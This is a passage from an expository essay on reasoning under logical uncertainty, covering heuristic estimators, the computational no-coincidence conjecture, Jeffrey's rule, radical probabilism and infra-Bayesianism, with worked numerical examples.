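They think the earlier work on probabilities for sentences, from Gaifman's to logical induction, was mainly about coherence and learning from examples. A logical inductor would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture as soon as someone presented the argument above. It might come to give weight to such arguments after many of them had succeeded, just as it learns frequencies through trading. Human mathematicians are perhaps in the same position, since they have found by experience that these arguments tend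 to work but have no formal account of what makes one valid.

### Errors that should be unpredictable

The six properties are not restrictive enough. For logic circuits, an algorithm based on linear programming satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) bases a further requirement on Bayesian theory. A Bayesian who expected to raise her estimate tomorrow would raise it today. By analogy, a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

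Their example is Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

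Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The first formal version of the idea, *iterated estimation*, requires that

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

After the first proof, for instance, the estimate of the estimate after the second proof must be 90.5. That later estimate will actually be 90, but knowing this requires working through the second proof.

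The second version, *error orthogonality*, brings in another quantity X. For any Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error that remains in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of X that uses only the arguments in Π. Under the rule, the second should not help predict the first. Let X be the sixth digit of √101. If the estimate of Y already uses the proof about that digit, its remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits, which the digit of √101 does not help predict. If the estimate of Y did not use that proof, a high digit would suggest that the estimate was too low, and adding a multiple of X could improve it.

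Both rules are hard to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case that returns G(Y | Π′) whenever the question has the form "what is G(Y | Π)?". The program would then obey the equation without reasoning any better about anything else. The rules also give little help to someone designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences refer to the estimator's own code, which does not exist yet.

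### Two sums that are hard to combine

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a test that avoids self-reference. It uses a probability distribution over problems of one type. An estimate f of the true value Y is *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f) × X over the distribution is 0. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, and its errors are uncorrelated with the estimate itself, but it is not accurate with respect to c₁. Its error is 2c₁, and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2, so the errors are predictable from c₁.

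If several arguments each give an estimate, linear regression can combine them into one that is accurate with respect to all of them, but this requires knowing how the estimates vary together.

The first test problem is to estimate the average product of n correlated normal variables. An old theorem expresses this average as a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. There are 3 such pairings for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty. An argument can consist of adding up a well-organised part of this sum, which can be done quickly even when that part has exponentially many terms. Combining two such partial sums by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share.

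Counting the shared pairings is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle, and computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for that. The paper conjectures that no efficient combination of any other form is accurate either. It does give an approximately accurate method that estimates the overlap by sampling, but this method can take exponential time when the partial sums are nearly identical, for example when they differ by one pairing out of exponentially many.

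The second problem is to estimate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. The row totals give a quick estimate if one ignores the rule about columns. The column totals give another, and the total of the whole table gives a third. Regression combines the three accurately for tables of random normal entries, but it can give a negative estimate for a table with no negative entries. For a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is about −0.0025, while the true permanent is 0.

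For tables without negative entries, a more natural way to combine the estimates is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the whole-table estimate. The result is never negative, and a presumption of independence justifies the method, but it fails the accuracy test. Partly for this reason, and partly because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the two original rules. They still believed that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but they had not found a satisfactory way to formalize this.

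### Outrageous coincidences

The belief behind this work is that surprising patterns in mathematics have reasons. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote about unproved statements in 2023, mathematicians were confident that every digit is equally common in pi in the long run, though nobody had proved it. Gowers saw no sign of a reason for the digits to be uneven, and argued that without one, any unevenness would be an outrageous coincidence. His *no-coincidence principle* is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

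Chebyshev's bias is an example. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. A proof needs strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, but a heuristic argument is much simpler. If primes and powers of primes together split evenly between the two remainders, the primes alone must leave a remainder of 3 more often, because the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1.

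Most of the work on heuristic estimators took place at the Alignment Research Center. The centre's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about *reversible* circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Each circuit takes a string of 3n binary digits and outputs a string of the same length. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

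When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases would be about 1,024, and the chance of none would be about e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every digit has it for the obvious reason that every final 0 becomes a 1.

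The conjecture says that some efficient program V, given a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is advice of moderate length (polynomial in the size of the circuit) that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as a heuristic argument, and V is allowed some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n digits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n possibilities then matter for each setting of the first n digits. If the scrambling is the same for every setting, property P has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of holding. V may have to accept every circuit of this type, including those without the property.

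If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever an exponentially large search finds nothing, a short proof can show that there was nothing to find. The conjecture is much weaker than that because V only has to reject 99% of random circuits. To refute it, someone would have to show that every efficient program either rejects some circuit with property P, whatever short advice it is given, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. If property P is rare among random circuits, such a refutation would show that NP and coNP differ, because if they were equal, some V would accept exactly the circuits with property P and so meet both conditions.

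The Alignment Research Center does not expect a proof either. If the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because one cannot rule out that some circuit has property P purely by luck. The centre considers the conjecture more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than false for an uninteresting reason. An earlier version, about circuits that output 1 for every input, was true for an uninteresting reason, because a program could try a few random inputs without using any advice. Ordinary random circuits also often give the same output for every input, so the property was not a coincidence.

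*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) starts from a weaker form of the conjecture, in which V has to reject only 99% of the random circuits that lack property P. With one extra assumption, it proves that this form implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, notes that the weaker and original forms are equivalent if property P becomes vanishingly rare among random circuits as they grow. He thinks this is very likely. If P did not become that rare, he says, the conjecture would have to be abandoned, because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

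Hilton also suggests a way to judge whether a coincidence is outrageous without relying on taste. Ten binary digits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will happen, and none of those ten needs an explanation. A coincidence that takes ten digits to describe needs an explanation only if its probability is much lower than one in a thousand, and this threshold falls as the description gets longer.

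Random neural networks could take the place of random circuits. This requires a network's outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent, so that a pattern among them is surprising. In a very wide network with random weights, the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the nonlinear function its units apply averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The function tanh meets this condition, but the popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4 and meets it only if one subtracts that amount.

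### Explaining what a trained network does

The intended application is neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than one with random weights. This is a surprising mathematical fact about its weights, and a proof of it may be hopelessly long. Existing methods of interpretation look for explanations that people can understand, and there may be none. A heuristic argument would not have to be certain or understandable to people.

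One use would be to estimate the chance of rare and disastrous behaviour. If a network misbehaves once in a billion inputs, a tester would need to try around a billion random inputs to see it happen. An argument about the network's structure might give the probability directly. Another use would be to notice when a network gives a good-looking answer for an unusual reason. One would first find arguments that explain the network's low error in training, then check whether the same arguments also imply low error on a new input. If they do not, the network is doing well on that input for some other reason, which someone should investigate.

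These remain plans. Christiano and colleagues report that, for small random circuits and shallow networks, tracking covariances often gave much more reasonable estimates than tracking averages alone, but they give no figures. The Alignment Research Center says it might lose confidence that networks are explainable in this sense, and change direction, if its conjecture turned out to be false.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

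Even a perfect estimator would sometimes become less accurate as it received more arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, the estimator's estimate for each is 0, and someone proves that A is 1. The estimate for A + B + C rises from 0 to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has moved the estimate further from the true value.

Someone who picks the arguments can skew the estimate this way on purpose. If a sum has a hundred such terms, half of them 1 and half −1, an arguer who computes only the positive terms brings the estimate to 50, although the sum is 0. The estimator is then in much the same position as the reasoner who hears only theorems that a troll has selected. A Bayesian can defend herself by asking why the speaker chose those terms, but a purely deductive estimator cannot, because its correction for a term depends only on the term's place in the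 sum, not on how someone chose it.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect such selection or whether people should count the argument as a poor one. For the second option they mention *surprise accounting*, which penalizes an argument for every computation it contains. Suppose a circuit with twenty inputs outputs 1 in all 1,048,576 cases. Checking every case proves this, but the proof has about a million steps, and it is as surprising that they all came out right as that the circuit always outputs 1. A hundred-step argument from the circuit's design would explain far more with a much smaller penalty. The penalty would not stop a selective argument from misleading an estimator, but it would help people search for better arguments to supply.

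Some true sentences may have no good argument for them. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues hoped for an estimator that would keep every true sentence plausible. If some arguments pushed the sentence's probability towards 0, further arguments could always bring it back above some fixed positive level. The hardest case they found is the consistency of a strong theory such as standard set theory. The theory has infinitely many proofs, and if each had its own small chance of ending in a contradiction, at least one almost certainly would. An estimator would therefore start out nearly certain that the theory is inconsistent. The way the axioms build larger sets from smaller ones may be a reason to think otherwise, but they say nobody can judge whether it is enough without knowing much more about how an estimator would work.

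## Giving up conditioning, or giving up a single probability

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators change their estimates without conditioning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had long argued that rational people may do so too, although he was thinking about perception rather than mathematics. His view, *radical probabilism*, requires a person's probabilities to obey the probability axioms at every moment but lets her change them in ways other than conditioning. As Bradley (2005) explains in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey denied both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that only new certainties can justify a change of belief.

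### A cloth seen by candlelight

*Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) discusses Jeffrey's best-known example, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, she gives a probability of 30% to green, 30% to blue and 40% to violet. Afterwards she gives them 70%, 25% and 5%. To condition, she would need a sentence that looking at the cloth had made certain. She isn't certain that the cloth is green, and Jeffrey doubted that any sentence could capture the precise quality of what she saw. He thought the best we can do is describe the effect on her probabilities.

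*Jeffrey's rule* carries that effect over to her other opinions. If exactly one of the alternatives X₁, X₂, ... is true, then

P_new(H) = Σ P_new(Xᵢ) × P_old(H | Xᵢ).

Suppose H is the claim that a shop will sell the cloth tomorrow, and she gives H a probability of 40% if the cloth is green or blue and 80% if it is violet. Her probability for H was 56% before she looked, and is now 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 42%. If one of the alternatives becomes certain, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

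The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to describe the look itself, treating it as *virtual evidence*. She takes the look to be 56 times as likely as some baseline if the cloth is green, 20 times as likely if it is blue and 3 times as likely if it is violet. Multiplying her old probabilities by these numbers gives 16.8, 6 and 1.2, which add up to 24. Dividing each by 24 gives 70%, 25% and 5% again.

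The two methods handle several pieces of evidence differently. If one look leaves her at 70% for green and a later one at 40%, Jeffrey's rule ends at 40%. If the looks are reversed, it ends at 70%. Each figure must therefore already take account of everything she thought before. With virtual evidence, each piece of evidence multiplies her odds, so the order makes no difference. This makes it useful for combining opinions. Suppose someone gives a conjecture odds of 3 to 1. One expert's calculations favor it by 4 to 1, and another's count against it by 2 to 1. If the two experts worked independently, her odds become 6 to 1, or about 86%, even if she cannot follow either calculation.

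Jeffrey's rule assumes *rigidity*, which means that looking changes the probabilities of the colors but not the probability of anything else given each color. This assumption can fail. Before she looks, whether the candle has a tinted shade has no bearing on the color of the cloth. After she looks, learning that the candle has one should make her trust her eyes less, so her probability for green should fall back towards 30%. But the rule keeps the shade and the color independent, so her probability stays at 70%. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raised this kind of objection. Bradley finds other failures of rigidity and concludes that conditioning and its relatives are tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

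### What a bookmaker can still exploit

In the betting argument for conditioning, the bookmaker has to know before he places his bets how the reasoner will respond to E. If nobody can predict her response, he does not know which side to take.

The argument therefore requires a rigid response only from someone who knows in advance how she will respond to evidence. She must condition if the evidence makes something certain, and follow Jeffrey's rule if it does not. If her opinions change in a way she could not foresee, radical probabilism allows almost any new opinions, except that she may not raise a probability from 0.

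But a bookmaker can still exploit some patterns of change. Suppose she gives H 50% today and expects to give it 60%, on average, next week. Today she will pay him 60 cents for a note that pays her next week's price of a ticket on H, and she will sell him the ticket itself for 50 cents. Next week he sells the ticket back to her at the new price, which exactly covers what he owes on the note. He is 10 cents ahead whatever the new price is. Her present probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later.

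As in logical induction, a bookmaker could also profit from someone who changes her mind back and forth forever. This is not quite a Dutch book, because his profit isn't guaranteed and the swings might stop while he holds a losing bet. Her vulnerability counts against her only if one accepts a looser standard, such as the logical induction criterion.

### Thinking as a way of learning

Radical probabilism held little appeal for people who wanted to design reasoning machines, because a machine can condition on the exact readings of its sensors, which makes uncertain observations seem unnecessary. Demski argues that logical uncertainty gives designers a reason to take radical probabilism seriously, and says he can hardly imagine being interested in it otherwise.

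A person who thinks for another hour may change her mind without observing anything new. She may run a quick test that leaves her nearly sure, but not certain, that a large number is prime, and then have to adjust her other opinions. She also cannot plan all her responses in advance, because she cannot always know the result of a calculation before finishing it. Someone who came across a convincing proof of P = NP might not know what to think until she had studied it for weeks.

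Demski distinguishes two ways in which a person can endorse the opinions she will have after learning E:

- *Matching*: her later probability for H will equal her present P(H | E), for every H.
- *Deference*: if she supposes that her later probability for H will be p, her present probability for H under that supposition is p.

Suppose a reasoner will learn a lemma E tomorrow and then spend a week working out what it means for a conjecture H. She expects to end the week with a probability for H of either 90% or 30%, with equal chances, and would defer to either result. Her present probability for H given E must therefore be the average, 60%. Neither possible result equals 60%, so her probability at the end of the week cannot match her present conditional probability, as conditioning requires.

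She has no reason to regret this. Suppose someone offers her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if H is true. By her present probabilities, she expects to gain 10 cents if she buys it as soon as she learns E. If she waits until the end of the week, half the time she will buy at an expected gain of 40 cents, and otherwise she will decline. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 20 cents, so she should want to leave the decision to her later self.

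If she already knew that E would take her to 90%, deference would require her now to give H 90% conditional on E, and the two kinds of endorsement would coincide. They differ only when she cannot predict the outcome of her own reasoning. Demski had earlier wanted a reasoner to condition on "PA proves t", partly because he thought that planning ahead required matching, but a troll can exploit such a reasoner. He later concluded that planning ahead requires only deference, so she is free to form her later opinions by some better method than conditioning.

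As with logical inductors, deference cannot hold exactly for sentences about one's own later probabilities. It also need not cover every change in belief, since a person can trust her own careful thought and still refuse a drug that would change her beliefs at random. The betting rules do not determine which changes count as careful thought, and Demski admits that he relies here on a sensible interpretation of the theory rather than a theorem.

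### Can every change count as conditioning?

A Bayesian can reply that all these changes are still conditioning, on some event that the description left out. For the cloth, that event could be "it looks like *that*", with a probability of 56% if the cloth is green, 20% if it is blue and 3% if it is violet. Conditioning on this event gives exactly 70%, 25% and 5%. With finitely many possibilities, the same method can reproduce any change that does not raise a probability from 0.

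This reply is sometimes substantive. Someone familiar with candlelight might have those three figures before she looks, and conditioning would then determine what she should believe. She could also let the figures depend on whether the candle has a tinted shade, which solves the problem that Jeffrey's rule could not handle. Eisenstat's untrollable prior, which is updated by conditioning on announcements, is a mathematical example.

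The reply is much weaker when one can find the figures only by working backwards from the answer. A logical inductor's new prices come from a fixed point, and there may be several. One could describe the step as conditioning on "these are the new prices", but only after calculating them. Likewise, the person who studied the lemma could condition on "I ended the week at 90%" and, by deferring to that judgement, arrive at 90%, but the figure would still have come entirely from her week of reasoning. The reply therefore shows that Bayes's formula can describe any such change, but not that one can always use the formula to work out what the change should be.

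Yablo proposes a rule called *active conditioning*, which gives up rigidity even when something does become certain. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and someone has bet that all three will land heads, which has a probability of 1/8. She then becomes certain that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, and conditioning raises the probability to (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6. This is correct if she learns it from a sign that says only that those two coins did not both land tails. But suppose she sees one of the two land heads, cannot tell whose it is, and cannot see the other. The hidden coin and Cleo's each still have a 50% chance of heads, so her probability of winning should be 1/4.

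Active conditioning has her spread her probability over the facts that the event may have shown her, and then take an average:

P_new(H) = Σ P_new(it showed F) × P_old(H | it showed F).

She assigns probability 1/2 to having seen Al's coin and 1/2 to having seen Betty's. Her bet has a 1/4 chance of winning in either case, so the average is 1/4.

Ordinary conditioning gives the same answer if she uses the event "the coin on the left landed heads", since (1/8)/(1/2) is also 1/4. Yablo sees nothing definitively wrong with enriching the evidence like this, but he objects that the extra event would be bafflingly complex and that nobody could see its implications in advance. The coin example doesn't support this objection, because its extra event is simple. A faint memory, or a cloth seen in poor light, supports it better.

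His rule also lets logically equivalent sentences have different effects. Suppose a doctor says that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". By truth tables, this is equivalent to "sprained". But if the patient thinks the doctor is equally likely to have detected a sprain alone or both injuries, her probability for a break rises from 50% to 75%. A coherent reasoner must give the two sentences the same probability, although she can still learn from the doctor's choice of words.

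### Worlds that contain the reasoner

Radical probabilists still give each claim a single probability at any one time. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which drops the single probability to avoid assuming that the true process is among the reasoner's hypotheses (realizability).

Suppose a coin is fair, but someone is sure that it lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. Each head doubles the odds of "two thirds" and each tail halves them. If the tosses go on forever, heads will almost surely be ten ahead infinitely often, and so will tails. Her probability for "two thirds" will therefore keep rising above 99.9% and falling below 0.1%, although she conditions correctly on every toss.

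She could fix this by adding a third hypothesis, but that doesn't work for the world as a whole. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy, explains why. If predicting the world exactly takes more computation than the reasoner can do, none of the hypotheses she can use will predict it exactly. And the world contains the reasoner herself, and perhaps others who can compute more than she can. Two players of rock-paper-scissors, for instance, cannot both predict each other perfectly, because each would choose the move that beats the predicted one. Even Solomonoff's prior has this problem. Its hypotheses are all computable, but using it requires a halting oracle, so a world containing a reasoner who uses it is not among them.

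A reasoner inside her world therefore cannot at once have a single prior, be able to compute its predictions, rely on realizability for her guarantees, and have those guarantees cover worlds more complex than she is. Infra-Bayesianism drops the single prior and replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that the world has some simple properties she can learn.

### When only the even bits are predictable

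In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), an interview, Kosoy discusses someone who sees one binary digit a day and can find a pattern only in the even-numbered ones. To put figures on it, suppose that every even bit is 1 and that every odd bit happens to be 0. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses:

- Even bits are always 1, and each odd bit has a 90% chance of being 1.
- Every bit is the toss of a fair coin.

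For each pair of days, the actual bits have a probability of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 under the pattern hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the coin hypothesis. After ten pairs, the odds have moved by a factor of about 9,500 towards the fair coin. She has seen ten even bits in a row come up 1, but because of her mistake about the odd bits, she now gives the next even bit only about a 50% chance of being 1.

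Kosoy states this result as if it always holds, but it depends on the hypotheses. A Bayesian who treated the odd bits as fair tosses under both hypotheses would easily learn the pattern in the even bits. However, to choose such hypotheses, she has to know in advance which part of the world she will fail to understand.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Here it could contain every distribution on which all the even bits are 1, with no restriction on the odd bits. The reasoner finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then picks the plan for which this minimum is highest. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary opponent who selects the worst distribution "Murphy".

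Suppose she can bet a dollar at even odds on each day's bit, or decline. On even days, betting on 1 wins a dollar under every distribution in the set. On odd days, each bet is certain to lose under some distribution in the set, so she declines. She gains a dollar every second day, whatever the bits on odd days turn out to be.

Filan asked what she would lose by averaging over the set instead. She would lose the guarantee, because an average is a single distribution. Suppose the average gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1, and someone offers to bet $1.10 against her $1. She expects to gain 5 cents by betting on 1, but if the odd bits are all 0, she loses every time. With a prior that could learn from these losses, she would do better against a stream of 0s, but an opponent who used Putnam's construction to choose the odd bits could still make her lose every bet.

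### Keeping track of the other branch

Sets of distributions are hard to update. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, a reasoner sees how a fair coin landed, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. She does not know which of two environments she is in and assigns them no probabilities. In COPY, she gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, she gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever she says. If it shows heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

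Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table gives the expected reward for each way of completing this plan.

| What she says if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If she cannot randomize, she should plan to say "tails" every time. But suppose the coin shows heads and she simply conditions each environment on that fact. Either answer now gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so she no longer sees a reason to follow her plan.

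The solution is to remember what she would have received if the coin had landed the other way. That branch contributes 0.5 to her expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When she adds these amounts back, she gets the figures in the table and keeps to her plan. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore include this kind of amount alongside each distribution, and the distribution is not rescaled after each observation as it is in ordinary conditioning. Kosoy acknowledges that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in a different mathematical form.

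### What the theory guarantees

If the true distribution belongs to the set, the reasoner's expected reward is at least the worst case she calculated. This follows directly from how she chooses. It is harder to show that she can learn which of several sets is correct.

For pure prediction, Kosoy and Appel point to an earlier generalisation of logical induction. Given a list of incomplete models, such as "every other bit is 0", its forecasts converge to any model on the list that the true process satisfies. The forecasts need not become accurate about anything the model leaves open. The convergence is also weaker than in the classical theorems about Bayesians who come to agree.

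For decisions, the aim is to do nearly as well in the long run as someone who knew the correct hypothesis from the start. A standard method for repeated choices against an adversary achieves this if there are finitely many hypotheses and time divides into separate episodes, with nothing carried over from one to the next. Without such conditions, one experiment may do permanent damage. Kosoy has agreed with Demski that the general conditions for learning need more work.

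*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) applies convex sets to the more conventional problem of making a model work on data from a different source than its training data. It infers a set of distributions from several training sets and proves bounds on the model's error. When there are finitely many hypotheses, it proves bounds both with and without assuming realizability.

### A computer for the agent to consult

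Kosoy's proposal specifically for logical uncertainty is *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards and can also ask a computer to run any program for a limited time. The agent's prior includes the fact that the computer's answers are consistent with one another. A hypothesis can refer to a program without specifying its output, for instance "tomorrow's bit will be whatever this program prints". By running programs that need little computation, the agent may find patterns that help it predict the output of programs that need more. Kosoy introduced the idea as a rough sketch. In 2022 she told Filan that infra-Bayesianism addresses logical uncertainty to some extent by itself, and does so better with this addition.

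Savage's bettor, who has not calculated a digit of pi, could use a convex set of probability distributions that allows all ten values. If she judges each bet by its worst case, she will buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7 only if the ticket is free, because the digit might not be 7. She will sell one only for a full dollar, because it might be. No Dutch book is possible, because every bet she accepts, and every combination of those bets, has an expected value of at least zero on each distribution in the set. But she still has no useful price. To get one, she needs a narrower hypothesis, such as that about a tenth of these digits are 7s, and she has to learn it from other digits.

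Demski objects that Turing reinforcement learning keeps a fixed update rule, which radical probabilism shows to be unnecessary. Kosoy replies that the agent's beliefs about the outside world, taken alone, do change in the way Jeffrey allowed, because the computer supplies evidence that an observer of the world would not see. This reply again treats every change as conditioning on a richer event, but here the agent could have considered the specific event in advance, since it is that a certain program gave a certain output. Demski also finds the approach less informative about mathematical reasoning, because it does not require the agent to be certain of what it can easily prove. He suspects that some broader theory contains both views, perhaps a market for beliefs with separate buying and selling prices.

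### Objections to planning for the worst

Critics ask why anyone should choose plans by their worst outcome, since nobody plans the day assuming the worst case, such as a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't plan that way either. The agent has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses and considers the worst case only within each one. Some of those hypotheses put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that they are correct.

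Another critic asked why the opponent should not pick, say, the median outcome. Kosoy uses the worst case because the aim is to prove a minimum level of performance, and only the worst case provides one.

These answers work if the hypotheses divide up the uncertainty sensibly. Suppose an agent thinks a meteor may be about to hit the Earth. Working today is worth 10 if there is no meteor and 0 if there is, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 1 either way. If she puts both possibilities in a single set and follows the worst-case rule, she says goodbye, however far-fetched the meteor is. If she gives the meteor a probability of one in a million, she goes to work. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism insist on this distinction and would give the meteor a probability. But someone still has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities and which go into a set, because the worst-case rule doesn't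 settle that.
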